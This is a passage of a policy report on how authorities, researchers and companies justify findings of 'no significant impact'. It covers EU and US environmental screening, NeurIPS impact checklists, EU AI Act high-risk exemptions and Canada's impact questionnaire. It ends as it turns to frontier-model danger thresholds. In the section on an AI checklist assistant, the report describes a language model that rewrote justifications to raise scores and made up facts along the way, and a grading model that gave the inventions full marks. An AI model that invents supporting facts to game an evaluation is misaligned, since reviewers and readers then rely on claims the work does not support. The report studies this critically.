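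In its letter, the government mentioned the official criteria and Mellor's objections, then concluded that the hospital was unlikely to have significant effects "by virtue of factors such as its nature, size or location". This phrase comes from the regulations and would fit almost any building in England. At the time, English rules required decision-makers to give "clearly and precisely the full reasons" for deciding that a project needed an assessment, but they required no reasons for deciding that it didn't.

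Mellor argued that the public cannot judge whether such a decision is lawful without knowing the reasons. The judges held that the decision itself need not contain reasons, but that the authority must give them, or the relevant documents, to any interested person who asks. The reasons are sufficient if, together with any documents provided, they let people decide whether to go to court.

Objectors could use the ruling to challenge decisions. Freeths' *Environmental Impact Assessment and reasoning in screening opinions* describes a later Welsh case in which a resident asked a council why two wind turbines did not need an assessment. The council gave him inadequate reasons or none, and he won on appeal.

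But officials who give reasons only on request do so after the decision, when having to explain it seems to improve their judgement least. The ruling also doesn't help with projects that nobody is watching, because nobody will ask for the reasons behind an unexplained "no".

### The 2014 amendment

The EU closed this gap in 2014. Under the amended directive, an authority must publish the main reasons for a screening decision, whether or not it requires an assessment, and relate them to the directive's criteria. If it decides against an assessment because the developer has proposed measures to avoid some of the harm, it must also describe those measures. According to the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment's *ESIA profile*, member states had to apply the changes by 16 May 2017, and screening has a new 90-day limit.

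There is very little evidence on whether the quality of screening improved. Wood and Becker (2005) surveyed how planning authorities in England and Wales screened projects after a 1999 rule change, and stressed how much the decision depends on discretion. *Analysis of competent authority decisions on reports of EIA and SEA* (Peterson 2015) found that two authorities in Estonia varied widely in how they applied and documented the legal criteria, but it covered the approval of assessment reports, not screening. No study seems to have graded similar screening decisions from before and after the amendment.

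Member states now report how many screenings end without an assessment. The percentages below come from the counts in the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024).

| Country | Projects screened in 2021 | No assessment required, 2019 | No assessment required, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 1,295 | 98% | 98% |
| Germany | 4,147 | 97% | 96% |
| Romania | 9,494 | 97% | 91% |
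| France | 4,855 | 92% | 88% |
| Czechia | 443 | 86% | 87% |
| Italy (incomplete) | 933 | 91% | 81% |

The share fell noticeably in Romania, France and Italy. Officials there may have become more careful, perhaps because they now had to publish reasons. They may also have received larger projects. The Italian figures cover only 12 of 21 regions. Without figures from before 2017, or anyone checking the decisions, the counts don't show which of these explains the fall.

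An authority can also avoid the duty by deciding before formal screening begins. Ireland allows a "preliminary examination" of smaller projects, but *EIA Screening in Ireland*, by the engineering consultancy ORS, reports that the High Court has questioned whether such an examination is legally sufficient.

### Longer documents, or better judgement?

Critics of the American system argue that lawsuits lead agencies to write for judges. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) reports that NEPA's early impact statements were typically under ten pages long, before courts let opponents sue over the quality of a review. An agency that fears losing a case over a missing topic has good reason to add a chapter on it, whether or not the chapter is useful to the decision-maker. In 2023, Congress limited environmental assessments to 75 pages, not counting citations and appendices.

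*Understanding NEPA Litigation*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours reform, examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review was published. It concludes that litigation seldom changes reviews but often delays projects. It also reports that the yearly number of appeals was 56% higher than the rate from 2001 to 2015.

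The increase may partly reflect which decisions were counted. Danko and colleagues list an average of 22 appeals a year from 2006 to 2012 and 23 from 2013 to 2022, almost no change. The institute counts about 39 a year for the second period, so it evidently included decisions that they did not.

Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, makes a more basic objection to the study. Most NEPA cases start in district courts, and many end there, so a sample of appeals contains the disputes that lasted longest, and their average delay cannot describe NEPA lawsuits in general. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, added district court cases, for a total of more than 1,400, and acknowledged that its catalogue was incomplete. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) describes this as an improvement but argues that the recommendations still go well beyond the data.

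Defenders of the system point out that lawsuits are rare. Ruple, a legal scholar, examined litigation from 2001 to 2013 and found opponents challenged only one NEPA decision in 450. But those decisions include categorical exclusions, most of which are too minor to fight over. If every lawsuit had concerned an assessment or an impact statement, which together make up about 6% of reviews, opponents would have challenged roughly one in 27 of them. The chance of a lawsuit is surely much higher for a big pipeline, and officials who write defensively are probably thinking of such cases.

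Ruple's study also found that agencies that spent longer preparing an impact statement were less likely to face a challenge to it. This could mean that careful work prevents lawsuits, which would be the best evidence here that time spent on a review isn't wasted. It could also mean that opponents had more time to settle their differences with the agency, or that the statement had become too long to challenge easily. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing the predictions in the statements with what happened to the rivers and forests.

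European figures show that reviews can slow down for reasons other than lawsuits. Average screening time rose from 1.2 months in a 2010 study to 3.7 months in the European Commission's 2024 report, although the two studies used different questionnaires. Governments most often blamed delays on a lack of staff, expertise or money, followed by missing or poor documents. They did not list lawsuits, but they were asked only about the review itself, not what came afterwards.

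The evidence for delay in the cases that reach appeal is therefore fairly good. The claim that judges only make documents longer is weaker, because win rates cannot test it. An agency that improves an assessment because it expects a lawsuit may win the case or never be sued, so win rates would not show that the threat of a lawsuit led to the improvement.

### Changes since 2025

On 29 May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices ruled 8–0 that the lower court should have deferred to the agency, which did not have to study separate projects before and after the railway in the supply chain. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency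 Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes that the main opinion, joined by five justices, sums up the judge's role in the word "deference". Judges also don't have to cancel an approval just because they find an error in the review.

The agency in that case had written a full impact statement, so the justices did not have to decide how much deference to give a finding of no significant impact. Judges should arguably defer less to such a finding, because an agency that skipped the full study has given them less reason to trust its conclusion. Still, appeals courts have ruled for agencies more often overall since the decision. In Danko and colleagues' count, agencies won outright in 11 of 19 appeals in 2025 before the ruling and in 11 of 12 after it. All their full or partial defeats over environmental assessments came before it. Twelve cases is a small sample, but the change is in the direction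 one would expect from the ruling.

Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reported that judges had cancelled only three agency actions since the ruling, but that litigation did not appear to have slowed. Lawyers were now looking for glaring omissions and factual errors, which a deferential judge can act on more easily than disagreements about how much a study should cover.

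On 8 January 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality finalized its withdrawal of the regulations that told all federal agencies how to follow NEPA (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that an appeals court said in 2024 that the council had no authority to issue binding rules, and that in January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to rescind the regulations. Each agency now mostly follows its own procedures. The Act itself still requires agencies to publish the basis for a finding of no significant impact, but the amount of detail required may come to differ between agencies.

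California has reduced the number of projects that need a finding. Laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 June 2025 exempt many housing projects on urban sites of up to 20 acres, along with rural health clinics, food banks, day-care centres and some factories on industrial land. If a single condition keeps a housing project from being exempt, the agency has to study only the effects connected with that condition.

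According to Aspen Environmental Group's *CEQA Frequently Asked Questions*, a notice of exemption must still briefly state why the agency thinks the project qualifies. An opponent can argue in court that it doesn't, for example because the site covers 21 acres or lies outside the city. But evidence that the new residents would clog a nearby junction, which was enough to defeat the negative declaration in Colusa County, would no longer force the agency to write a report.

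## Impact statements and checklists in AI research

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main venues for publishing AI research. Since 2020 its organisers have asked authors about their papers' effects on society. This is a conference rule and not a law, so an unexplained "not applicable" will not end up in court, and it is mostly up to reviewers to challenge it.

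### From a statement to a checklist

In 2020 every NeurIPS paper needed a section on its broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. The section did not count towards the page limit. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the organisers told authors they could write that the section was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The organisers also supplied a sentence they could use, which *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

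The penalties for a poor statement were unclear. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but might reject one on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag a paper, and ethics advisers examined the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

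NeurIPS had more than 9,000 submissions that year, so only about one paper in 700 went through this check, and authors risked almost nothing by opting out. They also saved little, since most researchers in a small survey had spent less than two hours on their statement. A company can save far more by declaring that a law's stricter duties do not apply to its AI system.

The organisers dropped the compulsory section in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. A new checklist asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The organisers encouraged this discussion but did not reject papers for leaving it out. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, although the organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact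 Statements and Ethics Reviews*, add that the conference could now reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

The checklist had 18 questions in 2022 and 15 by 2024, when authors had to answer each one "Yes", "No" or "NA" and justify the answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints the guidelines. Under them, authors who answered "NA" or "No" on broader impacts were supposed to explain why their work had no effect on society or why the paper did not discuss it. Four years earlier, the organisers had supplied a stock sentence for denying any impact.

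An undated copy of the NeurIPS checklist instructions makes justifications optional, so the requirement to justify answers may have been introduced gradually. Under those instructions, "NA" could mean either that a question was not applicable or that the information was not available, and a reader can't tell which without a justification.

In 2025, NeurIPS told authors they did not need a section titled "broader impacts" and pointed them to the checklist guidance. The 2026 NeurIPS template still provides for a checklist that does not count toward the page limit.

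### How many authors saw no impact

Three groups of researchers read the statements and counted the denials. They used different definitions, so the similar percentages are partly a coincidence.

| Study | Statements examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues | All 1,898 from 2020 | Statements that effectively opted out | 185 (10%) |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 300 from 2020, chosen at random | Claims that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences | 27 (9%) |
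| Liu and colleagues | 231 from 2021, chosen at random | Claims that theoretical work has no effect on society | 18 (8%) |

Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and sorted the 361 shorter statements by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. The share of opt-outs would have ranged from 7% if they had counted none of the 74 to 11% if they had counted all of them. Their method would miss an author who took 100 words to argue that there was no impact.

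The other two groups developed their categories as they read the statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues' category includes authors who denied only direct harm and then described benefits, so it is not the same as opting out.

The most common reason for reporting no impact in these studies was that the work was theoretical. Some authors argued that they had only improved an existing method, so anyone who wanted to misuse the technology could already do so. This can be true of each paper even if the improvements together make misuse much easier, just as small costs add up across US rules. Others gave no reason and copied the organisers' sentence.

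The 8% figure for 2021 describes only authors who chose to discuss impact, because the discussion was now optional and those who saw no impact could leave it out. Liu and colleagues found a discussion in only 768 papers, or 33%. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", which could miss discussions worded differently, but they read a dozen of the papers without these phrases and found no such discussion. Making the section optional fairly clearly led most authors to drop it. It is less clear how much was lost, because many of the compulsory statements had been very short.

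None of the three groups asked experts in each field whether the denials were correct. Their figures show how often authors made these denials and what reasons they gave, but not how many real effects the authors missed.

### An AI assistant for checking the answers

Before the 2024 deadline, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a tool that commented on their checklist answers. For each question, the tool gave the language model GPT-4 the answer, the justification, the guidelines and the text of the paper. The model wrote suggestions and a score, which authors could see but reviewers could not. Authors saw the score as green for no significant concerns or orange for "needs improvement".

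Volunteers made 234 submissions to the tool, covering 184 papers. Every submission got an orange rating on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half got one on 12 or more. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. Even so, 70% of authors who completed surveys before and after using the tool found it useful.

The best evidence of what authors changed comes from 40 cases where they submitted a paper twice. In 39 cases, they rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Authors changed an answer in 22 cases. In three of these, they switched from "NA" to "Yes" on broader impacts, withdrawing a negative finding after reading the comments, but nobody checked whether they had added a discussion of impacts to the paper.

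It is also unknown whether the longer justifications were better. The tool raised its score for 13% of the answers with a new justification and lowered it for 5%. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, it raised the score for 7% and lowered it for 12%. That looks like a small improvement, but no human graded the justifications, and no control group revised its checklists without the tool. In the survey, 14 authors planned to add detail or references to their justifications, but only six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing to the paper itself.

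A second experiment gives a good reason to distrust the scores. The researchers had another language model rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions over three rounds, using the tool's feedback, without changing the papers. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting model sometimes invented facts, such as a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper or a placeholder link to supposedly available code. The tool gave these inventions full marks even though it had the paper to check them against.

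The models in both experiments are now old, and a newer assistant would probably catch an invented link more often, but authors also have newer models. If an organisation used software to reject the answers of officials who write "Not applicable" in every box, those officials could use software to write longer answers that are no better supported.

Little research has examined whether authors' checklist answers are accurate. *ReviewerGPT?*, an exploratory study from 2023, compared GPT-4's answers to 16 of the 18 checklist questions from 2022 with labels that a graduate student had assigned by hand. When the student was less familiar with the details, the researchers deferred to the author's own answer. These labels were reasonable for testing GPT-4, but they can't show how often authors are wrong. In a narrower field, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* found that most authors did not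 use their statements effectively to discuss the broader implications of their work. No study seems to have graded the reasons that NeurIPS authors now give for answering "NA" on broader impacts.

### A panel that could hold up the money

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter arrangement at Stanford University after its first year. Grant applicants to one of the university's AI programmes had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before receiving the money. They had to describe their project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they would reduce those risks.

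After the programme chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics read each one and its statement. They came from a panel that included philosophers, sociologists, doctors and computer scientists. The panel either cleared the proposal, with comments, or required a response. It could recommend against funding, but the programme made the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16: all six large ones and ten of the 35 smaller ones. It eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panel members raised an issue that the researchers had not mentioned. Some of these issues were probably minor, and some belonged to other kinds of review. Even so, most researchers who assess their own work seem to miss something that an informed outsider would ask about.

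One large proposal was for AI tutoring software. The panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers, and whether software designed to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design it for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity.

The panel could also be lenient. Another team was developing software to analyse satellite or aerial images. It argued that the project added little risk because authoritarian governments already had the resources to build such tools. Panel members noted that this argument depended on an untested assumption about which data such governments would prefer, but they did not require the team to respond.

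In the panel's early days, many researchers named a risk in their statements and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring a plan for reducing each risk. This made it harder to dismiss a risk in a sentence, but it can also lead researchers to write plans for negligible risks.

Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals the panel had not sent back would do so only if required. In the survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, but only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name something specific they had changed. One of the four said their team had made privacy its main research question. Another interviewee said the panel's advice came too late because the team had already collected its data.

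One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because members did not want the panel to embarrass them. This fits the research on accountability, since the team expected questions while it could still change its plans. NeurIPS authors, by contrast, usually fill in their forms after finishing the research.

These results are encouraging but not independent, since the people who designed the review also published the evaluation. There was no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied for the grants because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. A university can also give 41 proposals a level of attention that would be very hard to match at a conference. With two readers for each of 9,000 papers, reviewers would have to write 18,000 sets of comments.

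### When "not applicable" is the right answer

Someone who proves a theorem about how quickly an algorithm finds a solution may have no idea who, if anyone, will use it. If a form still requires the author to name an effect, they may well copy a stock one. Liu and colleagues found that authors who worried about misuse kept citing the same few examples, such as fake videos and surveillance. Such statements are not necessarily more informative than "not applicable".

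The 2024 guidelines allow for part of this objection. They state that many papers are expected to have no tie to a particular application, and that a paper on a general method for training neural networks does not need a warning that the method could help someone make fake videos faster.

Many of the opt-outs in 2020 were probably correct. Ashurst and colleagues found that 25% of authors in theory and 24% in optimisation opted out, compared with 2% in applications. Theory and optimisation made up 17% of the papers but about 43% of the opt-outs, roughly what one would expect if authors answered honestly.

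But theoretical work may still have effects. Three-quarters of the theory papers had some kind of statement. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample, 30 authors called their work theoretical but still described possible effects or allowed for indirect ones, slightly more than the 27 who saw no effects because their work was theoretical. One of the 30 thought their results could help people design better online privacy tools.

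Under the 2024 guidelines, "NA" means that the work has no societal impact, so an author who cannot tell whether it has any should answer "No" and explain why the paper does not discuss societal impact.

Either explanation can be short. "This is a theoretical paper" is a poor reason, because it would also apply to a proof that a widely used form of encryption is easy to break. A better reason might be "We prove that existing algorithms for this problem are already as fast as possible, so the result gives nobody a new capability." A reviewer who has read the proof can judge whether that reason is true.

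The Stanford panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers replied that living close to an ice sheet did not make sea-level changes worse for those communities. The panel accepted this reason and dropped the question.

NeurIPS reviewers could concentrate on the answers that look least plausible. In 2026 NeurIPS asks authors to state their paper's contribution type, such as "Theory" or "Use-Inspired", the latter being for work designed to meet the needs of a specific real-world application. An "NA" on broader impacts deserves a second look if the author chose "Use-Inspired", since the author has then said the work is meant to be used.

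## AI systems that providers declare not high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies many of its duties to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing whom to hire. A provider, roughly the company that develops and sells a system, can avoid those duties by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. This saves the provider far more work than a NeurIPS author saves by writing "not applicable", and a wrong conclusion can deprive somebody of a job. Providers will have to write down their reasons before they sell the system, but since July 2026 the law no longer requires them to publish a summary.

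### Four ways out of the high-risk category

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do any one of four things:

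1. Perform a narrow procedural task.
2. Improve the result of something a person has already finished.
3. Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. Prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives translating documents and indexing files as examples of preparatory work. Software that flags grades that don't fit a teacher's usual pattern is an example of the third condition.

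A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work.

It is not entirely clear whether meeting one condition is enough. The wording suggests that it is, but *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, tells providers to check both that the system avoids significant risk and that it meets a condition. The difference matters because the conditions describe kinds of task and do not cover error rates. Software that copies dates of birth from benefit claims does a narrow procedural task, but if it misreads one date in 50, some people will lose money they are owed. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines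 classification high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exemptions, which supports requiring both checks.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft guidelines require the provider to explain in the assessment why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. This requirement is more specific than the one for US agencies to publish a "factual basis", because it lists the questions to answer.

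The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also block some ways to abuse the exemption. A provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a human to approve the output. Splitting a system into modules that each look harmless doesn't work either, because the guidelines treat modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. Terms of service that forbid high-risk uses are not enough if the provider's marketing promotes those uses.

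### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells hospitals software that sorts job applications. The basic version reads the vacancy number each applicant typed in and puts the application in the matching folder. The advanced version scores applicants from 0 to 100 against the job description and lists the highest scores first. The Act's employment category includes systems that analyse and filter applications, so the company should assume that both versions are high-risk unless it can show otherwise.

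| Test | Basic version (folders) | Advanced version (scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Yes, it matches a number to a folder | No, it judges how well people fit the job |
| Improves finished human work | No, nobody has done anything yet | No, for the same reason |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | No | No |
| Preparatory task | Probably | The company might claim so, but the order affects whom recruiters read |
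| Profiling | No | Yes, it evaluates applicants from their personal data |
| Result | Exempt | High-risk |

A tool that materially influences employment decisions can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. This answers an objection the company might raise, that a recruiter makes the final decision in both cases. A recruiter with 300 ranked applications and one free afternoon may never reach the person in 250th place.

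A version between these two would be harder to classify, such as software that also sets aside applications for nursing jobs if they contain no licence number. Checking for a number sounds procedural, but if the software misses licences in an unfamiliar foreign format, it will filter out qualified nurses, and the hospital may never find out. The company could make a much better case for an exemption if a person checked every application the software set aside, because the software would then only be preparing that person's work.

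A bare finding for the basic version might read: "The system performs a narrow procedural task and is therefore not high-risk." This sentence names a condition and is true, but the company could paste it into the file for the advanced version, where it would be false.

A reasoned finding might read: "Hospitals will use this system in recruitment, which Annex III lists. We rely on the first condition. The system reads the vacancy number that the applicant entered and moves the application to the folder for that vacancy. It does not read the CV, score or rank anyone, or reject any application, and customers cannot turn these functions on. It therefore does not profile applicants. In a test on 2,000 past applications, it misfiled 11. Applications without a valid number go to a list that a recruiter checks daily."

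An inspector could check nearly all of this in an hour with a copy of the software. The inspector could also ask about the figure of 11, for example whether anyone noticed the misfiled applications before the vacancies closed.

### What the public register contains

The 2024 Act required providers to record each exemption in a partly public database. The required items listed in Statewatch's *Annex II* included the system's purpose, the condition the provider relied on, "a short summary of the grounds", and the countries where the system was available. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems go in a section that the public cannot see.

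In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Parliament and the national governments kept the duty. Their final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and deletes two items from the required entry.

| | 2024 Act | Commission's 2025 proposal | Law since 27 July 2026 |
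|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment before sale | Required | Required | Required |
| Entry in the EU database | Required | Abolished | Required |
| Condition relied on | In the entry | No entry | In the entry |
| Summary of the grounds | In the entry | No entry | Deleted |
| Countries where the system is available | In the entry | No entry | Deleted |

The public entry for the hospital software will therefore look much like the bare finding. The company will have its reasons, but only authorities have a right to ask for them. EU environmental law moved in the opposite direction. The *Mellor* ruling required authorities to give reasons on request, and the 2014 amendment required them to publish those reasons.

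The amended list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires a description of the system's intended purpose, which can expose inconsistencies in a careless provider's claims. If a provider writes that its software "identifies the strongest candidates" and also claims that it performs a narrow procedural task, a reader can see that the two don't fit together. A more careful provider would write "supports recruitment teams", which a reader would have no grounds to question.

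Deleting the list of countries may matter more than it seems, because an official in Portugal who wants to check the exempt recruitment tools sold there can no longer find them by searching the database for Portugal.

### Arguments over registration

Industry argues that registration should be abolished because a system that qualifies for an exemption is, by definition, not high-risk. On this view, a company that sells translation software shouldn't have to register it with the EU just because a court might use it. The final law partly reflects this argument. It states that the requirements should be "simplified and made more proportionate", but it also describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

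In January 2026, the EDPB (the board of national data protection authorities) and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the proposal to abolish registration. They warned that it would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. Civil society groups also opposed the change, because journalists and rejected applicants cannot question an exemption if they don't know it exists.

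The objectors have the better argument on registration itself. Industry's point assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, and the register exists partly so that others can check. The compromise also saves little money, because a provider has to write the full assessment anyway and could summarise it in two sentences in a few minutes. Companies may have worried more about revealing how their products work, or about giving critics something to quote. The first worry is reasonable, but a short summary need not contain any secrets. The summaries might also have turned into stock phrases within a year, as many NeurIPS statements did, in which case the public has lost less than it appears.

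The deletion could also make the exemption harder to correct. Under Article 6, the Commission must remove a condition if solid evidence shows that keeping it would weaken people's protection. A database of published grounds would have been an obvious place to look for that evidence. The Commission will now depend more on what national authorities find and pass on.

### Reclassification and fines

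No authority has to approve an exemption before the system goes on sale. The draft guidelines describe classification as a self-assessment supervised by national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a provider has wrongly declared a system not high-risk must evaluate the system. If the authority finds that it is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and to correct the problem by a deadline.

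A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules also faces a fine. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies.

The formula from the start of this report shows that a provider's incentive to claim an exemption depends heavily on whether an authority can prove its motive. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €10 million would spend €200,000 on complying with the high-risk rules, or €5,000 on documenting an exemption. If an authority reclassifies the system but accepts that the firm made an honest mistake, the firm pays the €200,000 late, plus perhaps €50,000 for the disruption. Claiming the exemption is then cheaper on average unless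 the chance of being caught exceeds 78%. If the authority proves that the firm was deliberately avoiding the rules and also imposes a fine of 3% of turnover, or €300,000, the cut-off falls to about 35%, which is still much higher than the chance most small software firms are likely to face.

Written reasons help here in a way they don't in the other cases. If the hospital software company documented an exemption for its advanced version and left out the scoring, the omission would be evidence that it knew about the problem. An honest company can use its file to show that it took the question seriously. But providers may buy a reassuring memo from a consultant mainly to use as a defence.

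Reviewing a system after it goes on sale has two main disadvantages. First, the authority needs a reason to look, and people rejected by a recruitment tool often don't know that it exists, let alone how its provider classified it. Second, by then the system may already have affected thousands of applicants, and the provider has customers and a published position to defend.

Requiring approval before sale would solve these problems, but authorities would have to read a file for every document translator and folder sorter used in a listed area, and providers would have to wait. The US wildlife agencies stopped requiring their own agreement on low-risk fire projects to avoid this sort of workload. Authorities could instead request the assessments for a random sample of registered exemptions each year, which the law already allows. This would take less work and give the first figures on how many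 exemptions have adequate support.

Some of this work will fall to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Under the Omnibus, it alone will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with certain exceptions. The AI Office would supervise the hospital software if the company that made it used its own model. If the company licensed another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the software. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

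### When the rules start to apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including Article 6, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, which enters the high-risk category by a different route, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty. But that duty depends on a conclusion under Article 6, so providers will presumably start registering exemptions in December 2027. Until then, there can be no reliable figures on how providers use the exemptions.

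Many older systems may never need an exemption. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider has sold one unit of the same type and model. The hospital software company could therefore launch its advanced version in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without claiming an exemption. If its customers are public hospitals, however, the system must comply by 2 August 2030.

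The guidelines are also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and invited comments before it adopts a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada asks its federal departments for a score instead of a yes or no. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to use software to make or support decisions about people or businesses must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. Each answer carries points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned.

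| Impact level | Score | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Not required |
| II | 26–50% | At least one form of expert review |
| III | 51–75% | At least one form of expert review |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two forms of expert review |

The reviewers can include specialists from another government body, academics and contractors. The department must publish the completed questionnaire, and it must publish the peer review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. If a Canadian government department used the advanced recruitment software, a rejected applicant could read the department's answer to each question. An applicant to a European hospital that used an exempt system could read the system's purpose and which condition for exemption its provider had claimed, but not the provider's reasons.

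A level I score is the closest equivalent to a negative finding, and officials have some influence over whether a system gets one. The questionnaire also gives points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting experts or testing for bias. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, the score falls by 15%. A system that scores 29% would be at level II and need a peer review, but this reduction would lower its score to about 24.7%, which is level I and requires no review. The department awards itself these points, much as British departments estimate the costs that determine whether the Regulatory Policy Committee sees their work. The measures may well have reduced the risk, but nobody outside the department has to confirm this before it skips the review.

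Publication partly makes up for this weakness, since anyone can redo the arithmetic and question an implausible answer. But to find systems that departments never assessed, someone would have to compare the published assessments with an independent list of the software that departments use.

The Canadian model would be difficult to apply to everything the EU Act covers. Canada's rules bind government departments, which have no competitors and already owe the public an explanation for their decisions. A private company has stronger reasons to keep its software confidential, and a questionnaire that suits a visa office may not suit a firm selling to hospitals in 27 countries. EU legislators could still borrow the idea of a middle level by requiring one outside expert's opinion before the sale of an exempt system that affects many people or comes close to profiling. Tools that sort files into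 folders or translate text would not need one.

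## How AI developers conclude that a model is below a danger threshold

A company that claims the EU exemption argues from what its software is for. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have to argue from what the model can do, because people use the same model for tasks as different as planning weddings and working out why a laboratory experiment failed. If developers find that a model can't do a dangerous task well enough to matter, they can release it without the stronger safeguards their own policies would otherwise require.

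### From a threat scenario to a finding

The argument usually has five steps, which are easiest to follow for chemical and biological weapons:

1. The developer describes a way that somebody could cause great harm. For example, a person with a basic technical background might try to make a known biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. There are two for these weapons in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help the person in the example. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.
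3. Staff and contractors test the model. Many tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Others are exercises in which experts attempt a project with the model's help.
4. Specialists decide whether the results amount to the ability described in step 2.
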